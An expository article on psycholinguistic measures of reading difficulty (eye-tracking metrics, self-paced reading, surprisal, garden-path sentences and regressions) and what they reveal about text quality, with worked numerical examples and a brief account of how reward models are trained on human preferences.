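# What psycholinguistic measures of reading difficulty indicate about text quality

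## What do eye movements and surprisal measure?

Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have several ways to estimate how hard a text is to read while someone is reading it. The most detailed is eye tracking, in which a camera records where a reader's eyes stop, how long they stay and when they go back. Researchers use these records to infer processing effort, the mental work of reading a stretch of text. They can also predict some of that effort without a reader by using surprisal, a number that is high for words that the preceding text makes unlikely.

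Most researchers in this area want to explain how reading works and rarely set out to grade writing. Still, it seems natural to expect that a text has something wrong with it if it takes a lot of effort to read. Since about 2024, some researchers have also tried using gaze data to steer or train language models, the programs behind chatbots, which makes it more important to know what effort indicates about a text.

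### How the eyes move

People see fine detail only in the centre of their vision, so readers must keep moving their eyes to bring new words into it. The eyes move in jumps called saccades. Schotter and Dillon (2025), in *A beginner’s guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading*, report that a typical saccade covers seven to nine letters and lasts 20–35 milliseconds for readers of English. Readers take in almost nothing during a saccade, so they take in text during the pauses between saccades, called fixations. Fixations last 200–250 milliseconds on average but can be as short as 50 or as long as 600.

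Readers skip about 30% of words, mostly short, common and predictable ones. *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search* (Rayner, 2009) reports that skilled readers fixate about 85% of content words (such as nouns and verbs) but only about 35% of function words (such as "the" and "of"). Readers often fixate long words a second time before moving on. Of the saccades, or jumps between fixations, 10–15% are regressions, which take the eyes back to earlier text. Most regressions go back only a word or two, and some merely correct a jump that landed in the wrong place.

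According to Rayner, readers make longer fixations, shorter saccades and more regressions as a text gets harder. A hard-to-read typeface has the same effects, and beginning and dyslexic readers also differ from skilled readers in these ways. Slow reading can therefore be caused by the typeface or the reader as well as by the writing.

### The measures, worked out for one sentence

Suppose someone reads "The committee praised the laconic mayor yesterday", with these made-up fixations:

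| Order | Word | Duration | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | committee | 230 ms | skips "The" |
| 2 | praised | 210 ms | forward |
| 3 | laconic | 250 ms | forward, skipping "the" |
| 4 | laconic | 180 ms | second stop on the same word |
| 5 | praised | 200 ms | regression |
| 6 | laconic | 160 ms | forward |
| 7 | mayor | 220 ms | forward |
| 8 | laconic | 140 ms | regression |
| 9 | yesterday | 240 ms | forward |

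A reader's eyes might stop on the word "laconic" for 250 ms and again for 180 ms, go back to earlier text for 200 ms, return to the word for 160 ms, move on, and later come back to it for 140 ms. The **first fixation duration** is the length of the first stop on the word (250 ms). The **first-pass reading time**, also known as gaze duration, is the time on the word before the eyes first leave it (250 + 180 = 430 ms). **Go-past time** runs from the first landing on the word until the eyes move beyond it, including any rereading of earlier text (250 + 180 + 200 + 160 = 790 ms). **Total reading time** is the sum of all stops on the word (250 + 180 + 160 + 140 = 730 ms).

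Go-past time is longer than total reading time here because it includes the 200 ms the reader spent back on "praised" and omits only the last 140 ms on "laconic", which came after the eyes had reached "mayor". Some researchers use a variant that excludes fixations on earlier words. Schotter and Dillon call it right-bounded reading time, and for "laconic" it is 590 ms.

Raw average reading times from different studies are hard to compare because studies can treat skipped words differently. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) assigns skipped words a reading time of zero. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, average total reading time over only the words that readers fixated. For the sentence about the mayor, the same eye movements give a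 mean of 261 ms per word under the first convention and 366 ms under the second.

Psycholinguists usually treat first fixation duration and first-pass reading time as early measures, and go-past time and total reading time as late ones. *Using Eye Movements From a “Read-Only” Task to Predict Text Comprehension* (Mézière, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links the early measures to recognising words, since common words get shorter first fixations than rare ones. It links the late measures to sentence integration, which includes working out the grammar and deciding what a pronoun refers to.

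The division is rough, because trouble with grammar shows up in fixations on a word as well as in rereading. "While Mary bathed the baby spat up on the bed" is a garden-path sentence. Its opening suggests that Mary bathed the baby, but "spat" shows that reading to be wrong. In 1982 Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner found that when readers of such sentences reached the word that settles the structure, they fixated it for longer and were more likely to regress.

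Cook and Wei (2019), in *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?*, object instead that total reading time includes first-pass time. Of the 730 ms on "laconic", 430 are first-pass time, so a long total need not mean much rereading. They prefer to report rereading time separately, along with how often readers regress. Schotter and Dillon warn against tying any measure to a single mental process, but they allow a modest inference from comparing two measures. If two texts differ in total reading time but not in first-pass time, the difference probably comes from rereading.

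### Self-paced reading

Eye trackers are expensive. Self-paced reading is a cheaper method that needs only a computer and a button. The reader presses the button to see each new word, and the computer records the time between presses. In the "moving window" version, dashes replace the rest of the text, and each word turns back into dashes when the next one appears.

*Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension* (Just, Carpenter and Woolley, 1982) compared button-pressing with eye tracking on the same short scientific passages. Readers took about 462 ms per word when they had to press a button, while mean gaze duration in eye tracking was 239 ms. Part of the gap arises because readers can't skip words when they have to press a button for each one. Mean gaze duration rose to 327 ms when only the words that eye-tracked readers had looked at were counted.

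Of the three displays tested, the moving window came closest to natural reading. Its times correlated with gaze durations at 0.57 across words, and readers slowed down in many of the same places, such as long words, rare words and the ends of sentences. A display that left earlier words on the screen did worse, because some readers pressed the button several times in a burst and then read the whole group. But readers cannot go back in a moving window, so it yields only one time per word, with no way to separate a first pass from rereading.

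### From gaze time to mental work

Inferring effort from any of these times requires assuming that the time the eyes spend on a word reflects the mental work the reader is doing on that word. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter set out this idea, now called the eye–mind assumption, in 1980. They combined it with a second assumption, called immediacy, that readers do as much as they can with each word as soon as they reach it.

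Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter gave the reasoning the same year in *Real Reading Behavior*. Readers can make out the meaning of only the words close to where they are looking. They glance at some words and pause for a second or two on others, and the long pauses can fall on the word that calls for extra work. The paper therefore argues that one can infer the mental load at each point in a text from these pauses.

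Just and colleagues later tested whether readers are still processing one word when they look at the next. In their eye-tracking data, the length and frequency of a word explained only 0.4% of the variance in gaze duration on the following word, while the following word's own length and frequency explained 23.8%. If that result held generally, researchers could attribute the time readers spend looking at a word to processing that word.

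The time readers spend looking at a word leaves out some of the work of processing it, because they start that work while still looking at the previous word. The evidence comes from the boundary technique, which *Predictive modeling of parafoveal information processing during reading* describes. The experimenter places an invisible boundary just before a target word and displays a different word, or random letters, in its place. When the reader's eyes cross the boundary, the computer swaps in the real word. Readers typically do not notice the change, but they spend longer on the target than readers who had the correct word in view all along. In a study of Chinese readers, *Further investigation of the impact of foveal and parafoveal word frequency*, a correct preview shortened first-pass time on the target by 78 ms when the preceding word was common and by 50 ms when it was rare.

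A word's difficulty can also affect reading after the eyes have moved on, which psycholinguists call spillover. *Spill the load* (Findelsberger, Hutzler and Hawelka, 2019) found spillover in both of its experiments. *Tracking the Mind During Reading* (Kliegl, Nuthmann and Engbert, 2006) analysed 222 people reading 144 sentences each and found that fixation durations depended on the previous and next words as well as the current one. The influence of the previous word is better established than that of the next word, which researchers still dispute. Schotter and Dillon point out that the next word's difficulty affects the current fixation only in analyses of large reading corpora, never in controlled experiments, and that the corpus effect appears even when the next word is masked.

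The timing of eye movements is another reason to expect only a loose fit between how long readers fixate a word and how long they take to understand it. According to Rayner, it takes about 175–200 ms to locate a target and launch a saccade towards it, which is most of an average fixation. Readers must therefore often start preparing the next saccade before they have finished processing the current word. Two leading models of reading differ on what triggers a saccade. In E-Z Reader, readers recognise one word at a time, and partial recognition of a word triggers the next saccade. In SWIFT, readers process several words at once, and a random timer triggers saccades, though difficulty at the current word can delay them. In both models, readers fixate hard words for longer, but the length of a fixation isn't simply the time it takes to understand a word.

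Some mental work may not affect eye movements. Thibadeau and colleagues expected readers to slow down at the main noun of a phrase, where they have to combine the meanings of all the words that modify it, but found no slowdown after accounting for word length. Gaze data alone cannot show whether combining the meanings takes no extra effort or takes effort that does not affect gaze.

The eye–mind assumption is still useful, but researchers have to look for effects on the following word as well as the word of interest, and they need a lot of data. Experiments on word recognition often look for differences of 5–25 ms in fixations that vary by hundreds of milliseconds, so researchers can infer very little from one reader's pause on a single word. Schotter and Dillon cite a recommendation of at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 readers and 40 sentences.

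### Surprisal

Surprisal comes from the text and a language model, with no reader involved. Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The surprisal of the word that actually comes next is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose that after "She stirred her coffee with a", a model gives "spoon" a probability of 1/2 and "pencil" a probability of 1/1,024. The surprisal of "spoon" is then 1 bit and that of "pencil" is 10 bits. A word that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The surprisal of a passage is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

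Gruteke Klein and colleagues used a small language model, Pythia 70M, to compute surprisal for 30 *Guardian* articles and for versions that language teachers had simplified. Surprisal averaged 5.01 bits per word in the originals and 4.77 in the simplified versions, a drop of about 5%. These averages are equivalent to typical word probabilities of about 1 in 32 and 1 in 27. The drop per paragraph was much larger, from roughly 600 bits to 463, or 23%, because the teachers also shortened the average paragraph from 120 words to 97.

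A word's surprisal depends on the model used to calculate it and the context the model is given. Readers tend to slow down at words with high surprisal, but a high value doesn't show why a word was unlikely. In "She stirred her coffee with a pencil," the word "pencil" could be the writer's mistake, a joke, or an accurate description.

### What "text quality" can mean

A text has high reading ease if it demands little processing effort as people read it. A medicine leaflet that reads "Take two tablets every four hours" is an example. People probably also understand the leaflet, in that they could put it away and still say what to do. Because researchers usually test understanding with questions after the reading is over, Gruteke Klein and colleagues distinguish it from reading ease. They also distinguish reading ease from people's ratings of how readable a text is.

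Interest differs from ease of reading. An easy leaflet can be dull, and people will work through a difficult page on a subject they care about. Rudolf Flesch devised a well-known readability formula, which scores text difficulty from features such as word and sentence length. In 1948 he thought that data on how easily and with how much interest adults read a passage would be a far better basis for such a formula than children's answers to test questions, but no such data existed at the time.

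Now suppose that the right dose is one tablet. The leaflet is then incorrect but just as easy to read. The manufacturer deceived its customers if it knew the dose was wrong and printed it anyway, but not if the dose was a misprint. A leaflet can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, by leaving out a side effect or implying more certainty than the evidence supports.

Finally, readers' overall preference is whichever version they would pick if offered two. They may weigh any of these qualities, but only if they can detect them. Someone who does not know the right dose might well choose the short, wrong leaflet over a longer, correct one.

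Developers often train language models directly on overall preference. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model adapted to output a single score for a response. If the chosen response has score a and the rejected one has score b, the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). Equal scores give 0.5, and scores of 2 and 1 give about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices more probable, which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the paired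 choices don't include people's reasons, any feature that winning responses tend to share can raise the score, such as accuracy, an easy style or a confident tone.

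## How closely does surprisal track reading time?

Readers spend about 2 to 4 milliseconds longer on a word for each extra bit of surprisal. The pattern holds in eleven languages from five language families. But the effect is so small that researchers need data on many words to detect it, and surprisal predicts reading times poorly in garden-path sentences, which are among the hardest to read.

### Surprisal theory

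The claim that reading time should follow surprisal comes from surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008. In the theory, as Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) explain it in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, a reader partway through a sentence has many possible interpretations, some more probable than others. Each new word rules out some interpretations, and the reader shifts the probability of those interpretations onto the ones that remain. The theory holds that the effort of reading a word is proportional to the size of this shift.

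Suppose a reader has four interpretations of a half-read sentence, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The next word fits only the interpretations at 0.15 and 0.10, so the probability of meeting that word was 0.25. The two surviving probabilities must now add up to one, so each grows by a factor of 1/0.25, or four, to 0.6 and 0.4. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a set of probabilities has moved, is the average logarithm of new probability over old, weighted by the new probabilities:

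0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.15) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.10) = 2 bits

The surprisal of the word is −log₂ 0.25, which is also 2 bits. The two values always match because the probability of every interpretation that remains possible is multiplied by 1/p, where p is the word's probability, and the logarithm of 1/p is −log p. The proof assumes that each word either fits an interpretation or rules it out completely.

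The size of the shift therefore equals the surprisal mathematically, but experiments must test whether reading time is proportional to that shift.

The theory also implies that grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world affect reading time only by changing how probable the next word is. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, illustrate this with a pair of sentences. People read "who" faster in "After the show, a performer who had really impressed the audience bowed" than in "After the show, a performer bowed who had really impressed the audience", where a clause describing the performer is less likely at that point. The probability of "who" is the probability of such a clause multiplied by the probability that the clause begins with "who". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the surprisal of "who" is the surprisal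 of the clause plus the surprisal of "who" as its first word.

### Linear or logarithmic?

Smith and Levy describe a simpler account in which readers guess each word before reaching it, choosing words as often as they actually occur in that context. Only wrong guesses add reading time, each by a fixed delay, so the average reading time is a baseline plus (1 − p) times the delay, where p is the word's probability in context. Reading time therefore falls linearly as p rises. Brothers and Kuperberg prefer a version in which readers prepare for many words at once, each in proportion to its probability, which predicts the same linear relationship.

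The linear and logarithmic accounts differ in how much a given change in probability affects reading time. The table uses Brothers and Kuperberg's estimate of a linear effect, 27 ms between an impossible word and a certain one, and Smith and Levy's estimate of a logarithmic effect, 3.75 ms per bit.

| Fall in probability | Extra time if linear | Extra time if logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 2.7 ms | 0.6 ms |
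| 0.02 to 0.01 | 0.3 ms | 3.75 ms |

If reading time depends linearly on a word's probability, a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 increases reading time ten times as much as a drop from 0.02 to 0.01, because the difference is ten times as large. If it depends on the logarithm of probability, the drop from 0.02 to 0.01 has about six times the effect of the other, because halving the probability adds one bit of surprisal, while the drop from 0.9 to 0.8 adds only 0.17 bits.

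This matters for judging text because most words in ordinary prose are hard to guess. In Smith and Levy's data, most had a probability below 0.1. If reading time were linear in probability, making a word nearly certain would save readers time, but replacing a very unlikely word with a fairly unlikely one would save almost none.

Smith and Levy also offer an argument for a logarithmic relationship that does not assume readers weigh interpretations. They suppose that people process a word in small pieces and take longer on unlikely pieces. The word's probability is the product of its pieces' probabilities, while its processing time is the sum of their times. A logarithm turns products into sums, and as the pieces get smaller, the total time approaches a logarithmic function of the word's probability for almost any rule linking a piece's probability to its time.

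For example, under the guessing rule, a piece with probability p takes 1 − p units of time. If readers process each word as a single piece, words with probabilities of 1/100 and 1/10,000 take 0.99 and 0.9999 units, which is practically the same. If readers process each word in a hundred equally likely pieces, the words take 4.5 and 8.8 units. The less likely word now takes about twice as long, as a logarithmic rule would predict.

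### The experiments

Smith and Levy tested the shape of the relationship between surprisal and reading time on two sets of data. One was a record of ten people's eye movements as each read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text. The other came from 35 students who read passages of American English in a self-paced reading task. Smith and Levy estimated each word's probability with a model that relies mainly on the two preceding words. They then fitted a curve that could take any smooth shape, controlling for word length, word frequency and position in the text.

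Reading time was a logarithmic function of word probability, from near-certain words down to words with a probability of one in a million. The difference in reading time between probabilities of one in a million and one in 100,000 was as large as the difference between 1% and 10%. Nine of the ten eye-tracked readers showed the effect individually. In eye tracking, an unlikely word slowed reading on that word and the next one. In self-paced reading, the slowdown began only on the following word and lasted for three words, but the total delay was nearly the same.

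Brothers and Kuperberg objected that Smith and Levy had not controlled which words appeared where. In natural text, probabilities based on the two preceding words correlate at about 0.8 with word frequency, which is known to have a logarithmic effect of its own. Frequency might therefore explain some of the logarithmic curve.

For their own experiment, they put each of 216 words in three sentences that differed in how predictable they made the word. "Glasses" was easy to guess in "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear glasses in class" but not when the sentence began "Her mother was adamant that". They measured predictability with a cloze task, in which about 90 people saw the start of each sentence and wrote the next word. On average, 91% of people gave the target word for the most predictable sentences, 20% for the middle ones and 1% for the least predictable.

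The 216 participants in the self-paced reading experiment took 933 ms to read the target and the next two words when the target was highly predictable (91%), 953 ms when it was moderately predictable (20%) and 957 ms when it was unpredictable (1%). The drop from 91% to 20% therefore added 20 ms, while the drop from 20% to 1% added only 4 ms. If the effect were logarithmic, the second drop would have added about twice as much time as the first. Brothers and Kuperberg also found a linear pattern when 36 students named pictures after hearing a sentence, and in pooled data from eight earlier eye-tracking experiments with 218 participants.

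In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024), Shain, Meister and colleagues analyzed over 2.2 million data points from six English datasets of people reading natural text. Three datasets used eye tracking, two used self-paced reading, and one used the Maze task, in which readers choose at each step between the real next word and a wrong one. The team estimated word probabilities with five language models and tested each candidate curve relating probability to reading time on data they had not used to fit it.

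Surprisal predicted reading times better than raw probability or surprisal raised to other powers. A flexible curve relating surprisal to reading time did no better than a straight line.

If each bit of surprisal adds the same reading time wherever it falls, as the straight line implies, the time due to surprisal depends only on the total number of bits in a passage. Writers would then save readers no time by spreading surprising words out evenly. Shain and colleagues caution that curves close to the straight line fitted almost as well, so very surprising words may slow readers slightly more than the line predicts.

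The best-controlled experiment therefore favoured a linear relationship, in conflict with the evidence from natural text, which favoured a logarithmic one. The likely cause is that a cloze task with 90 respondents cannot distinguish a word with a one-in-a-thousand probability from one with a one-in-a-million probability, and the logarithmic account predicts large differences in reading time between such words. Brothers and Kuperberg had anticipated this problem, but adding probabilities from two language models did not explain reading times any further.

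Shain and colleagues reanalysed the same reading times in *Are word predictability effects really linear?* (2024) using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and this time the effect was logarithmic. Adding GPT-2's surprisal to its raw probability improved predictions of reading time, but adding raw probability to surprisal did not. The reanalysis suggests that people doing a cloze task give the most typical answer and neglect other plausible ones. After "The web had been spun by the large", nearly everyone writes "spider", though the sentence could continue with "multinational".

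In *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear*, Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded eye movements as people read the same sentences that had given Brothers and Kuperberg a linear result. First fixation duration and first-pass reading time both varied with the logarithm of a word's probability, most clearly when the probabilities came from GPT-2. This is strong evidence that the logarithmic relationship doesn't come only from uncontrolled text.

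The evidence now favours a logarithmic effect of word probability on reading time, though linear effects may still exist in other measures. *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions* examined the N400, an electrical brain response to words, and found that a mixture of both functions fitted it best. Shain and colleagues looked for the same mixture in reading times. In the largest dataset where adding raw probability improved the fit, its effect was the opposite of what was expected, with more probable words taking longer to read.

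### How much time a bit costs

Most of this work used English. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) extended it to languages including Korean, Turkish, Hebrew and Finnish. In each language, between 29 and 54 native speakers read translations of the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. Adding surprisal from a multilingual model improved predictions of first-pass reading time in all eleven languages, and a curve fitted the relationship between surprisal and reading time no better than a straight line.

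Each extra bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 ms to first-pass time on the word itself and up to 2 ms on the next word. Smith and Levy's figure for English, 3.75 ms per bit, is similar, though their method assigned more of the delay to the next word. Wilcox and colleagues also found that reading time depended, more weakly, on how uncertain the next word was before readers reached it, which suggests that readers partly plan their time in advance.

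In the earlier example of someone stirring coffee with a spoon (1 bit) or a pencil (10 bits), the nine extra bits would add roughly 18 to 36 ms to the time spent reading "pencil", which is small compared with fixations that range from 50 to 600 ms. The simplified *Guardian* articles averaged only 0.24 bits per word less than the originals, which at this rate would save readers at most a millisecond per word.

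Wilcox and colleagues report how much more probable the observed reading times become when a statistical model includes surprisal as well as word length and frequency. For first-pass time, the average gain in log-likelihood was between 0.012 and 0.040 per word, depending on the language. They do not report the share of variance explained, but if the errors are normally distributed and the logarithms are natural, surprisal explains about 2% to 8% of the variance that length and frequency leave unexplained.

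Even that range overstates how well surprisal predicts any one reader's times, because Wilcox and colleagues first averaged each word's reading time over all the readers, which removes much of the noise. By comparison, word length and frequency together explained about 24% of the variance in Just and colleagues' gaze data. Surprisal reliably affects reading time, but it is a weak predictor of how long a particular person will look at a word.

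### Why better language models predict reading less well

For years, the models that predicted text best also predicted reading times best, but that trend later reversed. Shain and colleagues found that the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted reading times substantially better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that surprisal fitted reading times better as a model trained on more words, up to about two billion, after which the fit declined (recounted in Michaelov and Levy, 2026, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*). More powerful models give relatively low surprisal to rare words, especially nouns and adjectives. Readers still slow down on those words, so the models underestimate how long people need to read them.

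In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than people can. They attribute this to the huge amount of text that models train on, their better long-term memory of it, and their better short-term memory of what came earlier in the passage. On this view, a model with humanlike memory would predict reading times well again.

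Michaelov and Levy propose instead that reading time depends mostly on very short stretches of text. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability by counting sequences of n words. A bigram model uses two-word sequences, so it predicts each word from only the one before it. Across 55 short English passages, a word's frequency and its bigram surprisal correlated best with most measures of reading time. The correlations weakened as the sequences got longer.

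They then followed three families of language models through training. The more closely a model's surprisal matched bigram surprisal at a given point in training, the more closely it matched first-pass reading time. The correlation between the two matches was between 0.97 and 0.99 in all three families and in both sets of reading data.

The timing of eye movements partly supports this explanation. Readers usually start preparing to leave a word no more than about 450 ms after first looking at the word before it. They are still retrieving a word's meaning 300 to 500 ms after first seeing it, so they often have to decide when to leave a word before they have combined the previous one with the rest of the sentence. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites a related finding that the early stages of a language model's internal processing predict first-pass measures better than the model's surprisal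 does.

Other results suggest that short sequences can't be the whole explanation. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) estimated surprisal for Spanish text while giving a model different amounts of context. The standardised effect of surprisal on total reading time was 0.050 when the model had only the previous three words and 0.073 when it had twenty, so three words gave most of the effect but not all of it. Michaelov and Levy also found that language models at their best predicted reading times slightly better than n-gram counts, and they do not claim that readers ignore wider context. Their evidence is correlational, and a model's memory for rare words improves during the same part of training as its predictions become less like bigrams. Limits on human memory and readers' reliance on nearby words could therefore both contribute to the reversal.

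Goodkind and Bicknell (2021), in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, found that short-range word statistics affect reading times even after accounting for surprisal given the full context. This is a problem for the strict form of surprisal theory, which holds that expectations affect reading only through a word's probability in context.

The strongest language model available is therefore probably a poor choice for estimating reading effort from surprisal. It may assign a fairly high probability to an obscure technical term in a specialist article, giving the word low surprisal even though most readers would stop at it.

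### Garden-path sentences

Surprisal theory should also explain why readers slow down at "spat" in the earlier example, "While Mary bathed the baby spat up on the bed". The word fits only an interpretation that had seemed unlikely, so its surprisal should be high.

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers first use ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, accounting for word length, frequency and position. They then compare garden-path sentences with unambiguous versions, such as the same sentence with a comma after "bathed". From the surprisal of each version, they predict how much longer readers should take in the garden-path version on the word that settles the structure and the two words after it. If surprisal fully explained the difficulty, the estimate from ordinary sentences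 would also correctly predict the slowdown in garden-path sentences.

Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that surprisal greatly underpredicts how much readers slow down when a word resolves a temporary ambiguity in a sentence. At 3.75 ms per bit, an extra delay of 100 ms would require about 27 extra bits, so that word would have to be around a hundred million times less likely than in the unambiguous version. There is no reason for a language model that has learned English grammar to assign a verb such as "spat" so low a probability.

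*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* tests the idea that people keep fewer interpretations in mind than language models do. If a reader has dropped the correct interpretation, "spat" is nearly impossible for that reader, even though a model still gives it a reasonable probability. Surprisal theory could then still hold, and the problem would be that the models' probabilities don't match the reader's. Alternatively, going back and rebuilding a sentence may take work that surprisal does not measure. Shain and colleagues include garden paths among the influences on reading effort that may not reduce to surprisal, but they do not regard the question as settled.

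Either way, the failure limits what we can learn about writing from surprisal. Most editors would correct a sentence that misleads readers about its structure, but someone comparing drafts by average surprisal could easily miss it. Surprisal would rise by only a few bits on one word, while readers would lose much more time than that increase predicts.

### Different reasons for the same score

As with the pencil in the coffee, surprisal does not show why a word was unexpected, and even a perfect estimate of what readers expect would not change that. Consider the last word of each of these sentences:

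- "The minister will resign on Tuseday" contains a typo.
- "The minister's replacement is Oyelaran" contains a name that is rare in English text.
- "The minister's apology was a wet umbrella" contains a fresh metaphor.
- "The minister's entire fortune came from snails" reports a startling fact, if it is true.

Suppose a language model gives each of these words a probability of 1 in 16,384, which is a surprisal of 14 bits. At 2 to 4 ms per bit, readers should spend about 28 to 56 ms longer on each one than on a word they were certain to see.

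The 14 bits can come from different sources. After "replacement is", a reader may well expect a name, so seeing one accounts for perhaps 1 bit. The other 13 come from not knowing which of thousands of names it will be. With "Tuseday", the reader may have half expected the day to be Tuesday, which accounts for 1 bit, and the misspelling adds the other 13. Smith and Levy count it as a strength of the theory that bits from every source add up to a single number. But an editor has to know the source, because only the typo needs correcting.

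## Does going back to reread mean the reader is confused?

Readers look back about twice as often when a sentence has misled them about its grammar. But they also look back to correct badly aimed eye movements or to check something they have already understood, and some confused readers never look back.

### Short regressions and long ones

A short regression can correct a saccade that overshot a word, so it doesn't necessarily mean the reader had trouble with the text. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *An information-theoretic analysis of targeted regressions during reading*, attribute many short regressions to errors of this kind. They describe longer regressions as a mixture of returns to a particular word and rereading from the beginning of the sentence. Some researchers think that readers also look back merely to give themselves time before taking in anything new.

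Regressions that correct a badly aimed eye movement can easily outnumber those related to comprehension. Paape and Vasishth (2022), in *Conscious rereading is confirmatory*, cite a 2017 experiment by Eskenazi and Folk in which people read phrases such as "wore a green gem around her neck". Readers regressed 17% of the time after the rare three-letter word, and Eskenazi and Folk classified 89% of those regressions as corrections. Readers therefore went back for comprehension only about 2% of the time. Three-letter words are easy to overshoot, so corrections are probably a smaller share of regressions elsewhere. Still, a count of all regressions partly measures how well people aim their eyes.

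Long regressions need not mean confusion either. Wilcox and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read "The novels in the library had started to go mouldy with the damp". They then saw the word "novels" and had to say whether it had appeared in the sentence. Some looked straight back to where it had been. The sentence is not ambiguous, and people who could aim so accurately had presumably not forgotten the word. The experimenters compared these eye movements to pointing at something while talking about it, which can help people remember it.

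### What selective reanalysis predicts

In 1982 Frazier and Rayner proposed that readers who have misread a sentence go back to the place where they went wrong and correct the mistake there. This idea is the selective reanalysis hypothesis. Take the garden-path sentence "While the team trained the striker wondered whether the damage would heal." According to the hypothesis, a typical reader does the following:

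1. The reader takes "the striker" as the object of "trained", so that the team seems to be training the striker.
2. The reader reaches "wondered", which needs a subject. The only candidate is "the striker".
3. The reader's eyes go back to "trained" or "the striker", where the mistake happened.
4. The reader works out that the team was simply training, and that "the striker" begins a new clause.
5. The reader moves on to "whether".

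A comma after "trained" prevents the mistake, so researchers compare the sentence with and without it. If the hypothesis is right, readers should make more regressions from "wondered" when the comma is missing, mainly to "trained" and "the striker". Readers who make these regressions should also be more likely to reach the right interpretation. Researchers check this by asking "Did the team train the striker?" or whether the sentence is acceptable English. A reader who has recovered should answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

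Frazier and Rayner thought that readers normally recover from a garden path this way, usually without being aware of it. But Wilcox and colleagues point out that only some readers in Frazier and Rayner's experiment went back to the ambiguous words. Others kept moving forward with longer fixations until they had apparently worked out the sentence.

### How often readers go back, and where they look

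The prediction about frequency is well supported. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read three kinds of garden-path sentence and unambiguous versions of each. In the garden-path sentences, regressions were 92% more frequent from the word that settles the structure and 102% more frequent from the next word. Surprisal from over 400 language models predicted increases of at most 8% and 21% at those two words.

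These results also help explain why surprisal underpredicts the difficulty of garden-path sentences. When readers moved forward from the critical word, they spent only 17 ms longer on it than in the unambiguous version, and surprisal from GPT-2 predicted 12 ms. When they went back, their go-past time was 313 ms longer, and the largest prediction from any model was 29 ms. Most of the delay that surprisal fails to predict therefore comes from readings in which people went back.

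A different formula for converting surprisal into time would not solve the problem, because words with similar surprisal can be followed by very different go-past times. Timkey and colleagues compared words with surprisal between 12 and 15 bits in garden-path sentences and in ordinary prose. They measured go-past time at the next word, where the effect was stronger. When readers regressed, go-past time averaged 1,840 ms in the garden-path sentences and 802 ms in the ordinary prose.

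The evidence on where readers look is weaker. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports which words people fixated after a regression. In "The hiker found the dog was an excellent companion", a reader who goes back from "was" might look at "dog", which is closest, or at "found", which is the source of the ambiguity. The closest word received the most fixations whether or not the sentence was ambiguous. But ambiguity increased fixations on "found" by a larger proportion than fixations on "hiker" or the closest word. Readers who only wanted more time would have no reason to favour "found", so some of the rereading was probably aimed at the mistake. The main text of the 2026 paper omits this analysis.

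*Retracing the garden-path* (Christianson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) examined the whole path of readers' eyes in two large eye-tracking experiments. Only a small percentage of readings followed a path that selective reanalysis predicts, and the paths varied a lot, even for the same reader. This is compatible with what Timkey's team found, because a slight preference for one word can show up in an average over hundreds of people even if few individual readings follow the predicted path.

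Garden paths are too rare to explain most regressions in ordinary prose, so Wilcox and colleagues compared two more general explanations. If readers go back to confirm what they have just read, they should return to words that make the current word more likely. If they go back because the current word has made them doubt an earlier one, they should return to words that fit badly with it.

The measure they used is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares the probability of a word with and without knowledge of another word:

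PMI = log₂ [p(current word | earlier word and the rest of the context) / p(current word | the rest of the context)]

In the frame "The ___ showed us their ___ last week", suppose that "portrait" has a probability of 1/400 in the second gap when the first is blank. If filling the first gap with "artist" raises that probability 16-fold, to 1/25, the PMI is 4 bits. If "nun" cuts it to an eighth, 1/3,200, the PMI is −3 bits. A reader who wants to confirm "portrait" should be drawn back to "artist", and one who has begun to doubt the first word should be drawn back to "nun".

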